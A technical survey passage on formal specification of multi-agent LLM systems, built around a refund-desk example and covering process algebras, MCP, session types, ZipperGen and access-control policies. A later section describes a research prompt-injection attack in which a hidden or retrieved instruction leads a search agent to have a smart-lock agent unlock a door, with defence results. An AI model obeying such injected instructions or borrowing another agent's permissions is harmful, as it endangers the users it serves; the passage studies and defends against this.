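LIMITED trace-refines PAYER, since it only leaves out some payments, but the failures check shows that after approve(1, 600) it refuses pay(1, 600), which PAYER never does. In the net, the same fault left a token on ToPayer forever, but other claims could still get past it. LIMITED is a single process that handles one claim at a time, so one claim for 600 euros also blocks all later ones. The right description depends on how the shop builds Payer.

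To express something like R5, a designer first hides the desk's internal events. The process DESK \ *H* behaves like DESK, except that the events in the set *H* become silent steps, written τ, which no observer sees and no outside process can block. If *H* contains all forward, report and approve events, only what concerns the customer remains. For a desk with a single request number, the requirement is

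ANSWER = ⊓ₐ receive(1, *a*) → (refuse(1, *a*) → STOP ⊓ pay(1, *a*) → STOP).

After receiving the claim, the desk may decline to refuse it or decline to pay it, but not both, so it passes the failures check. It passes partly because CSP assumes that hidden events happen as soon as they can, much as the net needed an extra assumption that enabled events eventually occur. Adding "⊓ STOP" to the choice in APPROVER describes an Approver who might never decide. The traces stay the same, but the failures check now fails because, after the trace receive(1, 40), the desk may decline to give either answer.

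If Checker and Intake sent each other clarification requests forever, hiding those messages would leave an endless series of silent steps, which CSP calls a divergence. The stable failures check does not detect this because the system would never reach a stable state. Chalmers and Pedersen describe a third model, failures-divergences, that does.

All three models leave out the scheduler that runs the processes. Pedersen and Chalmers had earlier checked the communication channels of the programming language ProcessJ, and the channels passed. When they added the language's scheduler to the model, FDR found that the scheduler could loop forever, taking processes that weren't ready out of a queue and putting them back. Three agents that share a quota of model calls could plausibly delay each other in ways that the four processes above do not show.

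### Channels that agents can send

CSP fixes each process's alphabet in advance. That works for the refund desk, but in many agent systems the available tools and agents can change during a run. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server change its list of tools at any time and notify clients of the change. An agent may also start helpers whose number depends on the task.

The pi-calculus lets processes send the names of channels over other channels. In a notation close to that of CSP, *c*!⟨*x*⟩ sends *x* on channel *c*, *c*?⟨*x*⟩ receives it, a dot means "then", a vertical bar puts processes in parallel and 0 is the process that does nothing. The pi-calculus adds a restriction operator, written (ν *c*)*P*, which creates a new channel *c* on which only *P* can send or receive.

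Suppose pay is a private channel between Payer and the payment tool, and Payer hands its work to a deputy:

(ν pay)(handover!⟨pay⟩.0 | TOOL) | handover?⟨*x*⟩.*x*!⟨17, 40⟩.0

The deputy, on the right, starts outside the restriction and cannot pay. After one step, in which it receives the name pay and puts it in place of *x*, the system is

(ν pay)(TOOL | pay!⟨17, 40⟩.0).

The scope of the restriction now includes the deputy, so the deputy can pay. In this example, Payer stops after the handover. If it kept running, it would still have the name, so sending a name copies access rather than moving it.

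Name passing can also repair the careless Payer. Let the Approver's software create a new channel *k* for each approval:

APPROVER = report?⟨*r*, *a*⟩.(ν *k*)(toPayer!⟨*k*⟩.0 | *k*?⟨⟩.tool!⟨*r*, *a*⟩.0)

PAYER = toPayer?⟨*x*⟩.*x*!⟨⟩.PAYER

This shows only one claim, which the Approver grants. The part after the bar is a listener that waits for one empty signal on *k* and then sends the approved claim to the payment tool. Only the Approver's software and the payment tool can use the channel *tool*. Payer decides when to pay but never handles the amount, and a second signal on *k* has no effect. R1 and R4 now hold for this claim whatever Payer's model does.

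However, R2 and R3 then no longer follow from a list. Payer could send *k* to Intake, and Intake could then trigger the payment. To prevent this, the designer needs a rule, usually a type system, that limits where names may be sent. *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) uses restriction to keep a server's API key private, and its proof that the key stays inside the server depends on types that forbid sending it.

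In the pi-calculus, any process that knows a name is authorized to use it. The guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, describes the identifier that a model carries from one call to the next as "a name, not a capability", and recommends that a server check on every call whether the caller may use it. On an MCP server without authentication, anyone who has the identifier can use it, as in the pi-calculus. For such servers, MCP recommends identifiers that are hard to guess and soon expire. The pi-calculus assumes that nobody can guess a private name, but a language model may repeat an identifier in any text it writes.

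### Is MCP equivalent to schema-guided dialogue?

Schlapbach's main result compares MCP with schema-guided dialogue (SGD), a research framework in which a dialogue model learns to use a service from a description it reads at run time. An SGD service offers intents, each with a name, a description, required and optional parameters, and a flag that marks transactions, which need the user's approval. An MCP tool, in Schlapbach's version, has a name, a description and a parameter schema. Schlapbach defines a mapping that turns every intent into a tool and claims to prove that the two are strongly bisimilar.

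Bisimilarity is a stricter relation than having the same traces. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems in which any step from one of two related states has a matching step from the other, with a corresponding label, and the resulting states are again related. For example, one Approver might read a report and then decide, while another decides before the report arrives. Both produce the same traces, report then approve or report then refuse. But after the report, the first can still approve or refuse, while the second can do only what it has already decided. No bisimulation relates the two Approvers, because the second cannot match both steps open to the first.

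Strong bisimulation requires one matching step for each step, silent ones included. Weak bisimulation lets a system take extra silent steps before and after the matching one. The rules that Schlapbach prints for a call with all its required parameters are these:

| Stage | SGD | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Intent goes to Execute (label: invoke) | Tool goes to Validate (label: call) |
| Check of parameters | none | Validate goes to Execute or Error (label: τ) |
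| Execution of a transaction | Execute goes to Result, if there is approval | Execute goes to Result |
| Execution of anything else | Execute goes to Result | Execute goes to Result |

The claimed strong bisimulation between SGD and MCP does not exist. An SGD intent performs invoke and reaches Execute. Its MCP tool can match this only with call, which leads to Validate, so a strong bisimulation would have to relate Execute to Validate. But Execute can immediately run the service, while Validate can only take a silent step, which Execute cannot match. Schlapbach's proof counts MCP's two consecutive steps as a match for SGD's single step, which only weak bisimulation allows. The mapping also turns SGD's Execute into a term called ToolCall, which has no printed rule, although this looks like a slip because the proof itself uses Execute.

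The claim still does not hold in general under weak bisimulation, because SGD's rule checks only that the required parameters are present, while an MCP schema also restricts their types and values. In Schlapbach's flight example, the permitted origins are ZRH, JFK and LHR. A request to fly from "Rome" has an origin, so the SGD intent goes on to Execute, but the MCP tool ends in Error. Adding the same check of values to SGD's rule could fix this.

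The approval condition is a harder problem. In SGD a transaction can run only with approval (R1 at the refund desk), and MCP's rules have no such condition. If the user withholds approval, the SGD process is stuck, but the MCP process runs the call anyway. The mapping discards the approval flag, so two intents that differ only in whether they need approval become the same tool. If both were bisimilar to that tool, they would be bisimilar to each other, and the approval condition would make no difference to behaviour. The equivalence can therefore hold at most weakly, and only for calls with valid parameters that need no approval.

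Schlapbach recognises that the flag is lost on the way back from MCP to SGD, and proposes an extended protocol, MCP+, with a field for required approval. A tool that writes or deletes data then receives a call, waits for a message on a channel named approval, and only then executes, so some approval precedes every execution. This is not enough for R1, because if two calls are waiting, one for 40 euros and one for 400, both listen on the same channel, and the approval meant for the first may release the second. A fresh private channel for each call, like *k* above, would solve this.

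### Does MCP mark side effects?

Schlapbach also states that MCP has no machine-readable flag for transactions. The protocol had something close to one a year before that paper. According to a post on tool annotations by the Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of March 2025 introduced optional fields with which a server can describe a tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol schema defines four that can be true or false:

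| Field | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | the tool may destroy or overwrite something | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | the tool may deal with outside entities | true |

None of them means exactly "needs approval", but readOnlyHint does mark whether a tool has side effects, and software can read it, so the claim is wrong as stated. The idempotentHint field is also relevant to R4, because a client may use it to decide whether to retry a payment that timed out.

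MCP does not guarantee that the marking is true or has consequences. Every field is a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced, and assigns contracts to the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Approval is a contract in Schlapbach's rules, because no step can occur without it, whereas MCP only recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls.

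The July 2026 version of MCP makes it possible to build the condition into a server. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, a tool can answer a call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A payment server that pays only on the second call puts the approval step back before the payment. The server still has to rely on the client to get the answer from a person. The same release removed the opening handshake between client and server, so Schlapbach's rule for that handshake applies only to earlier versions of MCP.

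### Nets and algebras compared

Both notations can express all five rules, though R5 may need added assumptions, but the effort differs. Nets show waiting items better. Five messages in a channel are five tokens on a place, whereas CSP needs separate processes for messages in transit and for counters. A place invariant also covers any number of requests, while FDR checks one finite instance. Nets can also show two independent actions in a single step, whereas a CSP trace must record one after the other.

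A process algebra is better at describing the agents as separate parts. R2 and R3 can be checked by reading the list of events in each alphabet, and the two kinds of choice separate what an agent decides from what others decide for it. The operators also preserve refinement. If a new Payer refines the old one, the desk with the new Payer refines the old desk, so the shop has to check only the part it replaced. Nobody can check a language model directly in this way, because nobody can list its traces. The designer must either assume a process that may do anything in its alphabet or have software enforce the description on the running agent.

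Groote and de Vink note that FDR does not support modal logic, whose formulas describe what can or must happen after a given action, so every requirement has to be written as a process. Their own toolset, mCRL2, accepts such formulas. They also report that CCS and ACP, another early process algebra, had no data types, so researchers had to add them later, just as Jensen added colours to Petri nets.

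## How can one global protocol be split into a part for each agent?

With a process algebra, a designer describes each agent of the refund desk separately and learns only after combining them whether they are compatible. The designer can instead write the whole exchange as a single global protocol and derive each agent's part from it. If the derivation is correct, every message one agent sends is one that another agent is ready to receive.

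### Why separately written agents get stuck

The standard example of agents that block each other is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers, from 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone follows the rule "take the left fork, then the right one", all five may take their left forks at the same moment, leaving no right fork free. The rule is harmless for one philosopher alone, just as each of the two precautions that locked up the refund desk was harmless by itself.

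Language models get stuck in the same way. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a model play the philosophers, all acting at once. They tested five models from 2025. GPT-5.2 deadlocked least often, in 25% of episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, in 90%. Players that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. The study's measure is broader than strict deadlock. It includes any episode that runs out of time and any moment when all forks are taken and nobody holds two, even though a philosopher could still put one down. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the smaller model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90% of episodes, with or without extra reinforcement learning.

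Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped deadlocking in 20 test episodes when the prompt told philosophers in even seats to take the right fork first and those in odd seats to take the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same effect, but one round made no detectable difference. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, but deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90% across models under the same protocol, so the model matters too. With only 20 episodes, the true deadlock rate after either change could be as high as 16%. A rule in a prompt can make deadlock rare but cannot guarantee that it never happens.

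### Global types and local types

Several traditions start from a single description of the whole protocol. A message sequence chart shows each participant as a vertical line, with time running downwards, and each message as an arrow between lines. The International Telecommunication Union has standardised the notation for communication protocols. Each chart shows one run, and larger notations combine charts into sets. In choreographic programming, the global description is a complete program that includes each participant's local computations, and a compiler turns it into one program per participant.

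Multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced, describe the permitted messages and leave the computations out. The main building block of a global type is

*p* → *q*: {*m*₁(*B*₁).*G*₁, *m*₂(*B*₂).*G*₂, …}

This means that *p* sends *q* one of the listed messages. If it sends *m*ᵢ, the message carries data of type *B*ᵢ and the protocol continues as *G*ᵢ. The word "end" closes the protocol, and a further operator repeats part of it. The global type of the refund desk, for one request, is

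Intake → Checker: forward(int, int). Checker → Approver: report(int, int). Approver → Payer: {approve(int, int).end, refuse(int).end}

A refusal is now a message to Payer, which it was not before. Without that message, Payer would wait forever for an approval.

A local type describes the same protocol from one agent's side. In a local type, ⊕ means that the agent chooses which of the listed messages to send, and & means that it accepts whichever of them arrives. These are the internal and external choices of CSP. Projection derives the local types from the global type. At each message, the sender's type gets a ⊕, the receiver's gets an &, and every other agent's gets a merge of what that agent must do in the different branches.

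| Agent | Local type |
|---|---|
| Intake | Checker ⊕ forward(int, int).end |
| Checker | Intake & forward(int, int). Approver ⊕ report(int, int).end |
| Approver | Checker & report(int, int). Payer ⊕ {approve(int, int).end, refuse(int).end} |
| Payer | Approver & {approve(int, int).end, refuse(int).end} |

A type checker then compares each agent's program with its local type. If all the programs pass, no agent receives a message it cannot handle, and the agents cannot deadlock. Deadlock freedom does not guarantee that every agent makes progress, however. *What is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example of a deadlock-free system in which two agents exchange messages forever while a third waits for a message that never comes. The types also do not express all of R1, since "int" requires the approved amount to be a whole number but not to equal the reported amount.

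A language model has no program to check against a local type. *Concordat* (2026), described on its page as typed sessions for agents, enforces the protocol by changing what the model is offered on each turn. Another solution is to generate the program around the model, so that the model never handles the protocol.

### When an agent cannot know which way the choice went

Suppose the shop also wants Intake to tell Checker what to do with the case file: "archive" after an approval, "keep" after a refusal. The end of the global type becomes

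Approver → Payer: {approve(int, int). Intake → Checker: archive.end, refuse(int). Intake → Checker: keep.end}

This makes sense as a description of the whole desk. But Intake takes no part in the exchange between the Approver and Payer, so it has no information about the decision. Its part would have to merge "send archive" and "send keep", but these can't be merged because a sender must know which message to send, so the projection is undefined. *Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2026) gives an example of the same form, with three roles and two greetings.

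The shop can repair the protocol by having Payer first send Intake either "paid" or "declined". Intake then has to merge two receptions, which is possible because an agent can wait for either message and act on the one that arrives. The original rule, plain merging, would still reject this protocol because it requires an uninvolved agent's part to be identical in every branch. Full merging, a later rule, accepts it. In choreographic programming, what an agent needs to know about another's decision is called knowledge of choice. Qin, Peressotti and Montesi (2026), in *Mech*, illustrate it with a shop that decides whether a customer should pay, be reimbursed or do nothing. The shop sends the label PAY, REIMBURSE or SKIP, and the customer's program branches on it.

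Separate programs can sometimes implement a protocol even when its projection is undefined. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) describes a protocol in which an arbiter selects one of two candidates as leader, and the winner informs the loser. Separate programs can easily do this, but the usual session type systems reject it because the arbiter's first message goes to a different receiver in each branch. Stutz and D'Osualdo give a projection that rejects only protocols that no set of local programs could implement. It needs memory polynomial in the size of the protocol, and it works as long as a single sender makes each choice. They prove that without this restriction, no algorithm can decide in general whether local programs can implement a protocol.

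The theory itself has needed repairs, which is a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Hou and colleagues recount that several published proofs for full merging assumed that any two agents' parts mirror each other, which full merging does not ensure. The projection was still sound, and Hou and colleagues supply a new proof. Masters and Yoshida set out general criteria for a correct projection and found that eight published projections meet them and four do not. With those four, a program can pass the type check and then take a step after which it no longer passes. Qin and colleagues checked the theory of choreographies in over 40,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and discovered that the textbook rules for nondeterministic choice allowed deadlocks.

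### ZipperGen

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid undefined projections by adding the missing messages automatically. Their language, implemented in Python as ZipperGen, has six forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | do nothing |
| msg *A*(*x*) → *B*(*y*) | *A* sends the values *x*, and *B* stores them in *y* |
| act *A*: *y* = *f*(*x*) | *A* runs *f* on its own values *x* and stores the result in *y* |
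| *P*₁; *P*₂ | each agent does its part of *P*₁, then its part of *P*₂ |
| if *c*@*B* then *P*⊤ else *P*⊥ | *B* alone tests *c* and chooses the branch |
| while *c*@*B* do *P*₁ exit *P*₂ | *B* alone decides whether to repeat *P*₁ or go on to *P*₂ |

The function *f* is an opaque action, such as a model call, a tool call or a human decision. Every decision has one owner, although the branches may involve other agents. In this language, the refund desk is

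```
act Intake: (r, a) = read_claim(message);
msg Intake(r, a) → Checker(r, a);
act Checker: policy = look_up(r, a);
msg Checker(r, a, policy) → Approver(r, a, policy);
act Approver: ok = decide(r, a, policy);
if ok@Approver then
    msg Approver(r, a) → Payer(r, a);
    act Payer: receipt = pay(r, a)
else
    act Approver: note = record_refusal(r)
```

The meaning of a workflow is a set of message sequence charts, each with one list of events per agent. Every message received must have been sent earlier on the same channel, and each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent. No event may causally depend on itself. The refund desk has two charts, one ending in a payment and the other in a refusal.

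To project a workflow, ZipperGen first computes its participation set, which contains every agent that sends, receives, acts or decides anywhere in it. For the first branch above, the set is {Approver, Payer}, and for the second it is {Approver}. When the owner of a decision has chosen, it sends a control message to every other agent in the two sets combined. The message contains the outcome, ⊤ (true) or ⊥ (false), and a tag κ that belongs to this particular decision. Here only Payer receives one. The other rules are simple. Each agent keeps its own actions, a message becomes a "send" for one agent and a "recv" for the other, and everything that does not concern the agent disappears. The results for Intake, the Approver and Payer are

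```
INTAKE
act Intake: (r, a) = read_claim(message);
send Intake(r, a) → Checker

APPROVER
recv Approver(r, a, policy) ← Checker;
act Approver: ok = decide(r, a, policy);
if ok@Approver then
    send Approver(⊤, κ) → Payer;
    send Approver(r, a) → Payer
else
    send Approver(⊥, κ) → Payer;
    act Approver: note = record_refusal(r)

PAYER
if Payer(z, κ) ← Approver then
    recv Payer(r, a) ← Approver;
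    act Payer: receipt = pay(r, a)
else
    ε
```

The first line of Payer's program waits for the control message, stores the outcome in *z* and branches on it. Intake's program doesn't include the decision, because neither branch involves Intake. If the shop adds the instructions about the case file, both branches involve Intake and Checker, so the Approver also sends each of them a control message. With these messages, the projection that was undefined for session types exists.

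Bollig and colleagues use a small example to show that such messages are necessary in general. Agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B has to take one step for each toss. They exchange no other messages, so B can keep count only if A sends it a message after each toss. Earlier systems also used this technique, including HasChor, a choreographic library that broadcasts the outcome of each condition.

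### What the theorem guarantees

By the main theorem, every run of the workflow can be obtained from some run of the separate programs by erasing the control messages. Conversely, erasing the control messages from any complete run of the programs gives a run of the workflow. In a refusal, the programs' run contains one extra message, the ⊥ from Approver to Payer. Erasing it leaves a run in which Payer does nothing, as in the workflow.

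Deadlock freedom follows from the lemma that gave ZipperGen its name. Agents pass from one part of a workflow to the next at different times. Intake, for example, has finished before Payer starts. The lemma shows that however far some agents have advanced into the second part, the others can still complete the first part consistently. Any partial run can therefore continue until every agent finishes. This excludes Masters and Yoshida's example of a third agent that can never finish, but it only shows that such a continuation exists. Bollig and colleagues state that they do not claim fairness under every scheduler.

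The projection also keeps the local programs small. For *n* agents and a workflow *P* with |*P*| syntactic elements, the local programs together have at most *n*|*P*| + 2(*n* − 1)|*P*| elements, which is O(*n*|*P*|). The first term covers the workflow's own elements, each of which appears at most once in each agent's program. The second covers the control messages, at most *n* − 1 for either outcome of each decision. ZipperGen never lists the system's states, so allowing 1,000 possible refund amounts instead of one does not enlarge the local programs, though it does enlarge the Petri net's reachability graph.

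Lean has checked all of these results. The formal version of the theorem explicitly requires that ordinary messages never use the type reserved for control tags. Otherwise an agent might mistake data for a decision, and erasing the control messages might also remove data.

Most of the shop's rules can be read directly from the workflow. Payer makes the only payment (R2), after the Approver's decision and with the number and amount that the Approver sent (R1). In practice, R1 holds only if "pay" is a plain tool call with those two arguments. If "pay" were a model call with access to the payment tool, the model could choose another amount inside the opaque action, and the theorem would still be true. R4 holds if the desk starts only one run per request. ZipperGen can store a run's history and resume after a crash without asking the Approver again, but a crash between a payment and its entry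 in the store could presumably still cause a second payment.

### Control messages need channels too

R3, which bans messages from Intake to Payer, does not follow from the text of the workflow. The workflow above complies with it, since its only control message uses the existing channel from the Approver to Payer. But suppose the desk should handle one claim after another. Intake is the agent that knows whether another customer has written, so the obvious solution is to put the whole workflow inside a loop that Intake owns:

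while more@Intake do (the workflow above) exit ε

Everyone at the desk takes part in the loop, so in each round Intake sends a control message to Checker, the Approver and Payer. The message to Payer breaks R3, although the global text never mentions such a message. If a gateway enforces R3 by blocking the channel from Intake to Payer, Payer is never told that a round has begun, and the desk deadlocks. The theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes an open channel between every ordered pair of agents.

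A designer must therefore read the projected programs as well as the workflow to check a rule about channels. One remedy is to start a separate run for each claim, which removes the loop. Another is to have Intake pass the value of "more" to Checker, which passes it to the Approver, and to make the Approver the owner of the loop. Qin and colleagues point out that knowledge of choice can travel through intermediaries in this way. R3 then holds, but the Approver needs new channels to Intake and Checker. The shop could also permit the channel from Intake to Payer for control messages only. Each message contains only a true-or-false value and a fixed tag, so it cannot include a customer's text, which is probably what the shop wanted to keep away from Payer.

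### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that every action returns a value of the declared type. Intake's model has to produce two numbers, so if it answers "about forty euros", the surrounding software must reject the answer or ask again. The theorem also covers only finite runs, so it assumes that every loop ends. In a complete run of the refund desk, each request ends in a payment or a refusal, as R5 requires. If a model call never returns, or the Approver never decides, the run stays incomplete but still counts as free of deadlock, because it could be completed if the answer came.

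Bollig and colleagues leave to future work both calls that never return and the timeouts needed to handle them. A timeout is hard to add because the other agents must learn that it has occurred, and the late answer may still arrive. They also plan to let an agent receive messages in any order. At present, an Approver who expects reports from two checkers must read them in a fixed order. The choreographies of Qin and colleagues can already express such a race. In one example, a doctor awaiting an X-ray and a blood test decides about surgery at once if the X-ray comes first, but waits for the X-ray if the blood test comes first. Bollig and colleagues also plan to derive monitors from the workflow to enforce safety properties around the opaque actions.

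### Workflows that a model writes

When nobody knows in advance how the agents should divide a task, ZipperGen can ask a language model, the planner, to write a workflow while the system runs. The software checks the workflow's syntax, types and data flow, then projects it and runs it. The theorem holds for every well-typed workflow, including one written by the planner. The planner never has to match sends with receives, which separately written programs tend to get wrong.

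Bollig and colleagues tested this by having the planner split an arithmetic expression among three calculator agents. In half of the runs, the expression contained a division by zero, and the whole result then had to be 0. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts each.

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Runs with the correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 each | 0 |
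| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 6 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but 6 gave the wrong number because they replaced only the division by 0 and not the whole expression. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. But this kind of error would still be possible, since the check covers coordination and not whether the task is done correctly.

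A generated workflow cannot read the variables of the workflow that called it, and it returns only its declared result, but its actions can still affect the outside world. If the refund desk's planner may use the action "pay", it can write a workflow that is well typed and free of deadlock but violates R1 by paying a claim without approval. To prevent this, the designer has to keep "pay" off the planner's list of allowed actions.

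### Agents with interests of their own

Projection gives each agent a program but doesn't give it an incentive to follow that program. This hardly matters at the refund desk, because all four roles work for the shop. But if the customer also sends an agent, that agent may gain by exaggerating the damage, and rules about the order of messages can't prevent this.

*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) extends choreographies to cover such cases. In the paper's example, a book sale, an ordinary choreography has the seller compute the price with a fixed function and the buyer accept any price below a budget. Pact replaces both steps with "choose", which leaves the decision open, as an opaque action does. A second construct, "values", declares what an agent cares about, such as the book's quality for the buyer. Pact also adds a participant called the world, which determines facts that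 no agent controls, including the book's quality. With these additions, every protocol corresponds to a formal game with players, moves, information and payoffs.

A solver then computes how an agent should act, given its beliefs about the others. In the book sale, the buyer sees only the price and reasons about what a seller would charge for a good or a bad book, while the seller reasons about how the buyer will interpret the price. The depth of this reasoning is adjustable. At depth 0, the buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality and accepts it readily. A seller who anticipates this charges a high price for any book. The deeper the reasoning, the less the buyer trusts the price. Gopinathan and colleagues identify this as the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot judge quality stop trusting what they see. A refund claim has the same structure, since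 the customer knows the damage and the shop sees only the claim.

An agent can use the analysis to decide whether to join a protocol and which offers to accept, but the results depend on assumptions the agent supplies. A "values" declaration lists the factors that matter to an agent. Gopinathan and colleagues deliberately leave out how much each factor matters, because no sensible negotiator would report that honestly. Each agent therefore has to guess the others' preferences and estimate how often books are bad or claims exaggerated. If the guesses are wrong, the recommended policy may be wrong too. The solver computes what an agent with those beliefs should do, but a language model in the same position may act differently, for instance because the other side talked it into a bad deal.

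Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet defined Pact's semantics formally or proved that its projection to game models is correct. They are still investigating how to compute equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, and how to check whether a protocol makes honesty worthwhile.

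## How are roles and permissions specified, and how far can permissions spread?

Projection gives Payer a program that ends by calling the payment tool, but it doesn't determine whether the tool should accept that call, or whether it would accept the same call from Checker. Permission languages specify who may make which calls, and most of them derive from a simple table.

### The access matrix and roles

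An access matrix has a row for each subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for each object, such as a file, a tool or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A matrix for the refund desk could look like this:

| | Customer messages | Refund policy | Approvals | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | read | | | |
| Checker | | read | | |
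| Approver | | read | write | |
| Payer | | | read | pay |

R2, the rule that only Payer can pay, means that only Payer's cell in the last column may contain "pay". *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) compares a column to an access list, which an object can use to decide whose calls to accept, and a row to a capability list, which records everything one subject may do.

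In role-based access control, the rows belong to roles, and a separate list records which agent holds which role. If the shop replaces the model behind Payer, it changes one entry on that list, just as it changed one token on Staff in the Petri net.

Some systems also rank the roles. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built a gate for web requests in which each rule *i* has a minimum role level ρᵢ and a set σᵢ of required scopes, which are individual capabilities. To satisfy a rule, a caller with level α and scopes σ must have α ≥ ρᵢ and σᵢ ⊆ σ, and the requested address and method must match the rule. The gate refuses a request that matches no rule.

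Levels alone are not enough for the refund desk. If Approver ranks above Payer, a rule that lets everyone at Payer's level or above pay also lets Approver pay, which breaks R2. Giving only Payer a separate scope for payments solves this. Iammongkol and colleagues leave out some features of standard role-based access control, including separation of duty, which forbids one agent from holding two conflicting roles. The shop would probably want this feature, because an agent with both the Approver and Payer roles could approve its own payments without breaking any of R1 to R5.

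### R2 and an amount limit in Cedar

A cell in the matrix either contains "pay" or does not, so it cannot express a limit of 500 euros. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released in 2023, can express such a limit. Each policy begins with "permit" or "forbid" and specifies the principal (who is asking), action and resource of the requests it covers. A policy can also include a condition that refers to further data, called the context.

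```
permit (
  principal in Role::"payer",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Tool::"payments"
);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { principal in Role::"payer" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The permit above would be enough for R2 if it were the only permit policy. But if a developer later added a policy that permits Checker every action on every resource, say to get a test running, only the forbid policy about roles would stop Checker from paying.

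The amount limit fails if the calling software leaves out the amount. The condition then produces an error, and Cedar ignores any policy whose condition produces an error, so the forbid policy has no effect and a payment of any size goes through. Putting "when { context.amount <= 500 }" on the permit is safer, because an error there removes the permission. This mistake is easy to make, whether a person writes the policy or a language model drafts it from an English sentence, but Cedar has a validator that can find such mistakes by comparing the policies with a declared schema.

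Cedar decides each request from the policies and the data supplied with it. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot enforce R1 or R4 by itself. The shop's software would have to look up the approved amount and whether the claim has been paid, and include both in the request's context. R1 then depends on the shop's records as much as on the policy.

### The confused deputy

The holder of a right delegates it by letting another agent benefit from it. The holder can either give the other agent the right, which changes the matrix, or use the right at that agent's request, which does not. Multi-agent systems routinely use rights on request. For example, Intake has no right to pay, but the shop uses it to send messages that can lead to payments.

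This creates the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets an agent that has it to act on its behalf. If Intake persuades Payer to pay a false claim, Cedar allows the request because its principal is Payer. Cedar has no information that Intake prompted the payment.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that one agent can use another's permissions in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework where agents broadcast messages to one another. The researchers installed a search agent with a hidden prompt instructing it to have the front door unlocked before every search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but when a user searched for something, it broadcast a request, and the smart-lock agent opened the door. The researchers got the same result with an honest search agent by placing the instruction in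 text that it retrieved.

### Permissions that depend on the path

To block such attacks, Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control, in which the system's operator sets rules that the agents cannot change.

Ji and colleagues' formal model contains users, agents, tools and databases. An agent is a function that takes its current context and a set of incoming items (user queries, tool results and retrieved documents). It returns a reply and a set of actions, each of which is either a tool call or a message to another agent. For a query *q*, let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils what the user wants. An agent escalates its privileges if it performs any action outside *T_q*. This definition covers the unlocked door, since searching the web doesn't require opening a door. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list *T_q* in advance, so SEAgent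 checks something simpler.

SEAgent tracks where information has travelled by keeping a graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every message, tool call and tool result. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and databases have labels too. A policy combines a path through the graph with a condition on the labels. The policy against confused deputies blocks a call to any tool rated above low sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unverified agent. In the example, the path runs from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock, so SEAgent blocks the call.

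Ji and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of test cases, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool under a central planner.

| Attack | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, theft of financial data | 46.1% | 0% | 0% |
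| InjecAgent, physical harm through a poisoned database | 80.0% | 54.6% if the text reaches the planner, 4.7% if it reaches a tool's compartment | 0% |

The attacks lead from untrusted text to a sensitive tool, and the policies forbid such paths, so the zeros are not very surprising and depend mainly on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. An action that matches no policy is allowed, whereas Cedar would deny it, so a sensitive tool with the wrong label has no protection.

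In a separate test with 52 tools, SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. With SEAgent's memory component on, 50% of tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent, although SEAgent did slightly better in the other tasks. The evidence on confused deputies is a single case study. Ji and colleagues also ran a multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or policies, so it measures speed and task success, not protection.

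At the refund desk, SEAgent's policy against injected text would probably block every payment, because every payment starts from a customer's message, which is external and unfiltered. The shop could add an exception for paths that pass through the Approver, but a path can include only agents, tools and databases, so the human Approver would have to be represented as one of these. Even then, the path would show only that the information passed through the Approver, not that the Approver agreed to the amount.

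### Can a right ever reach a given agent?

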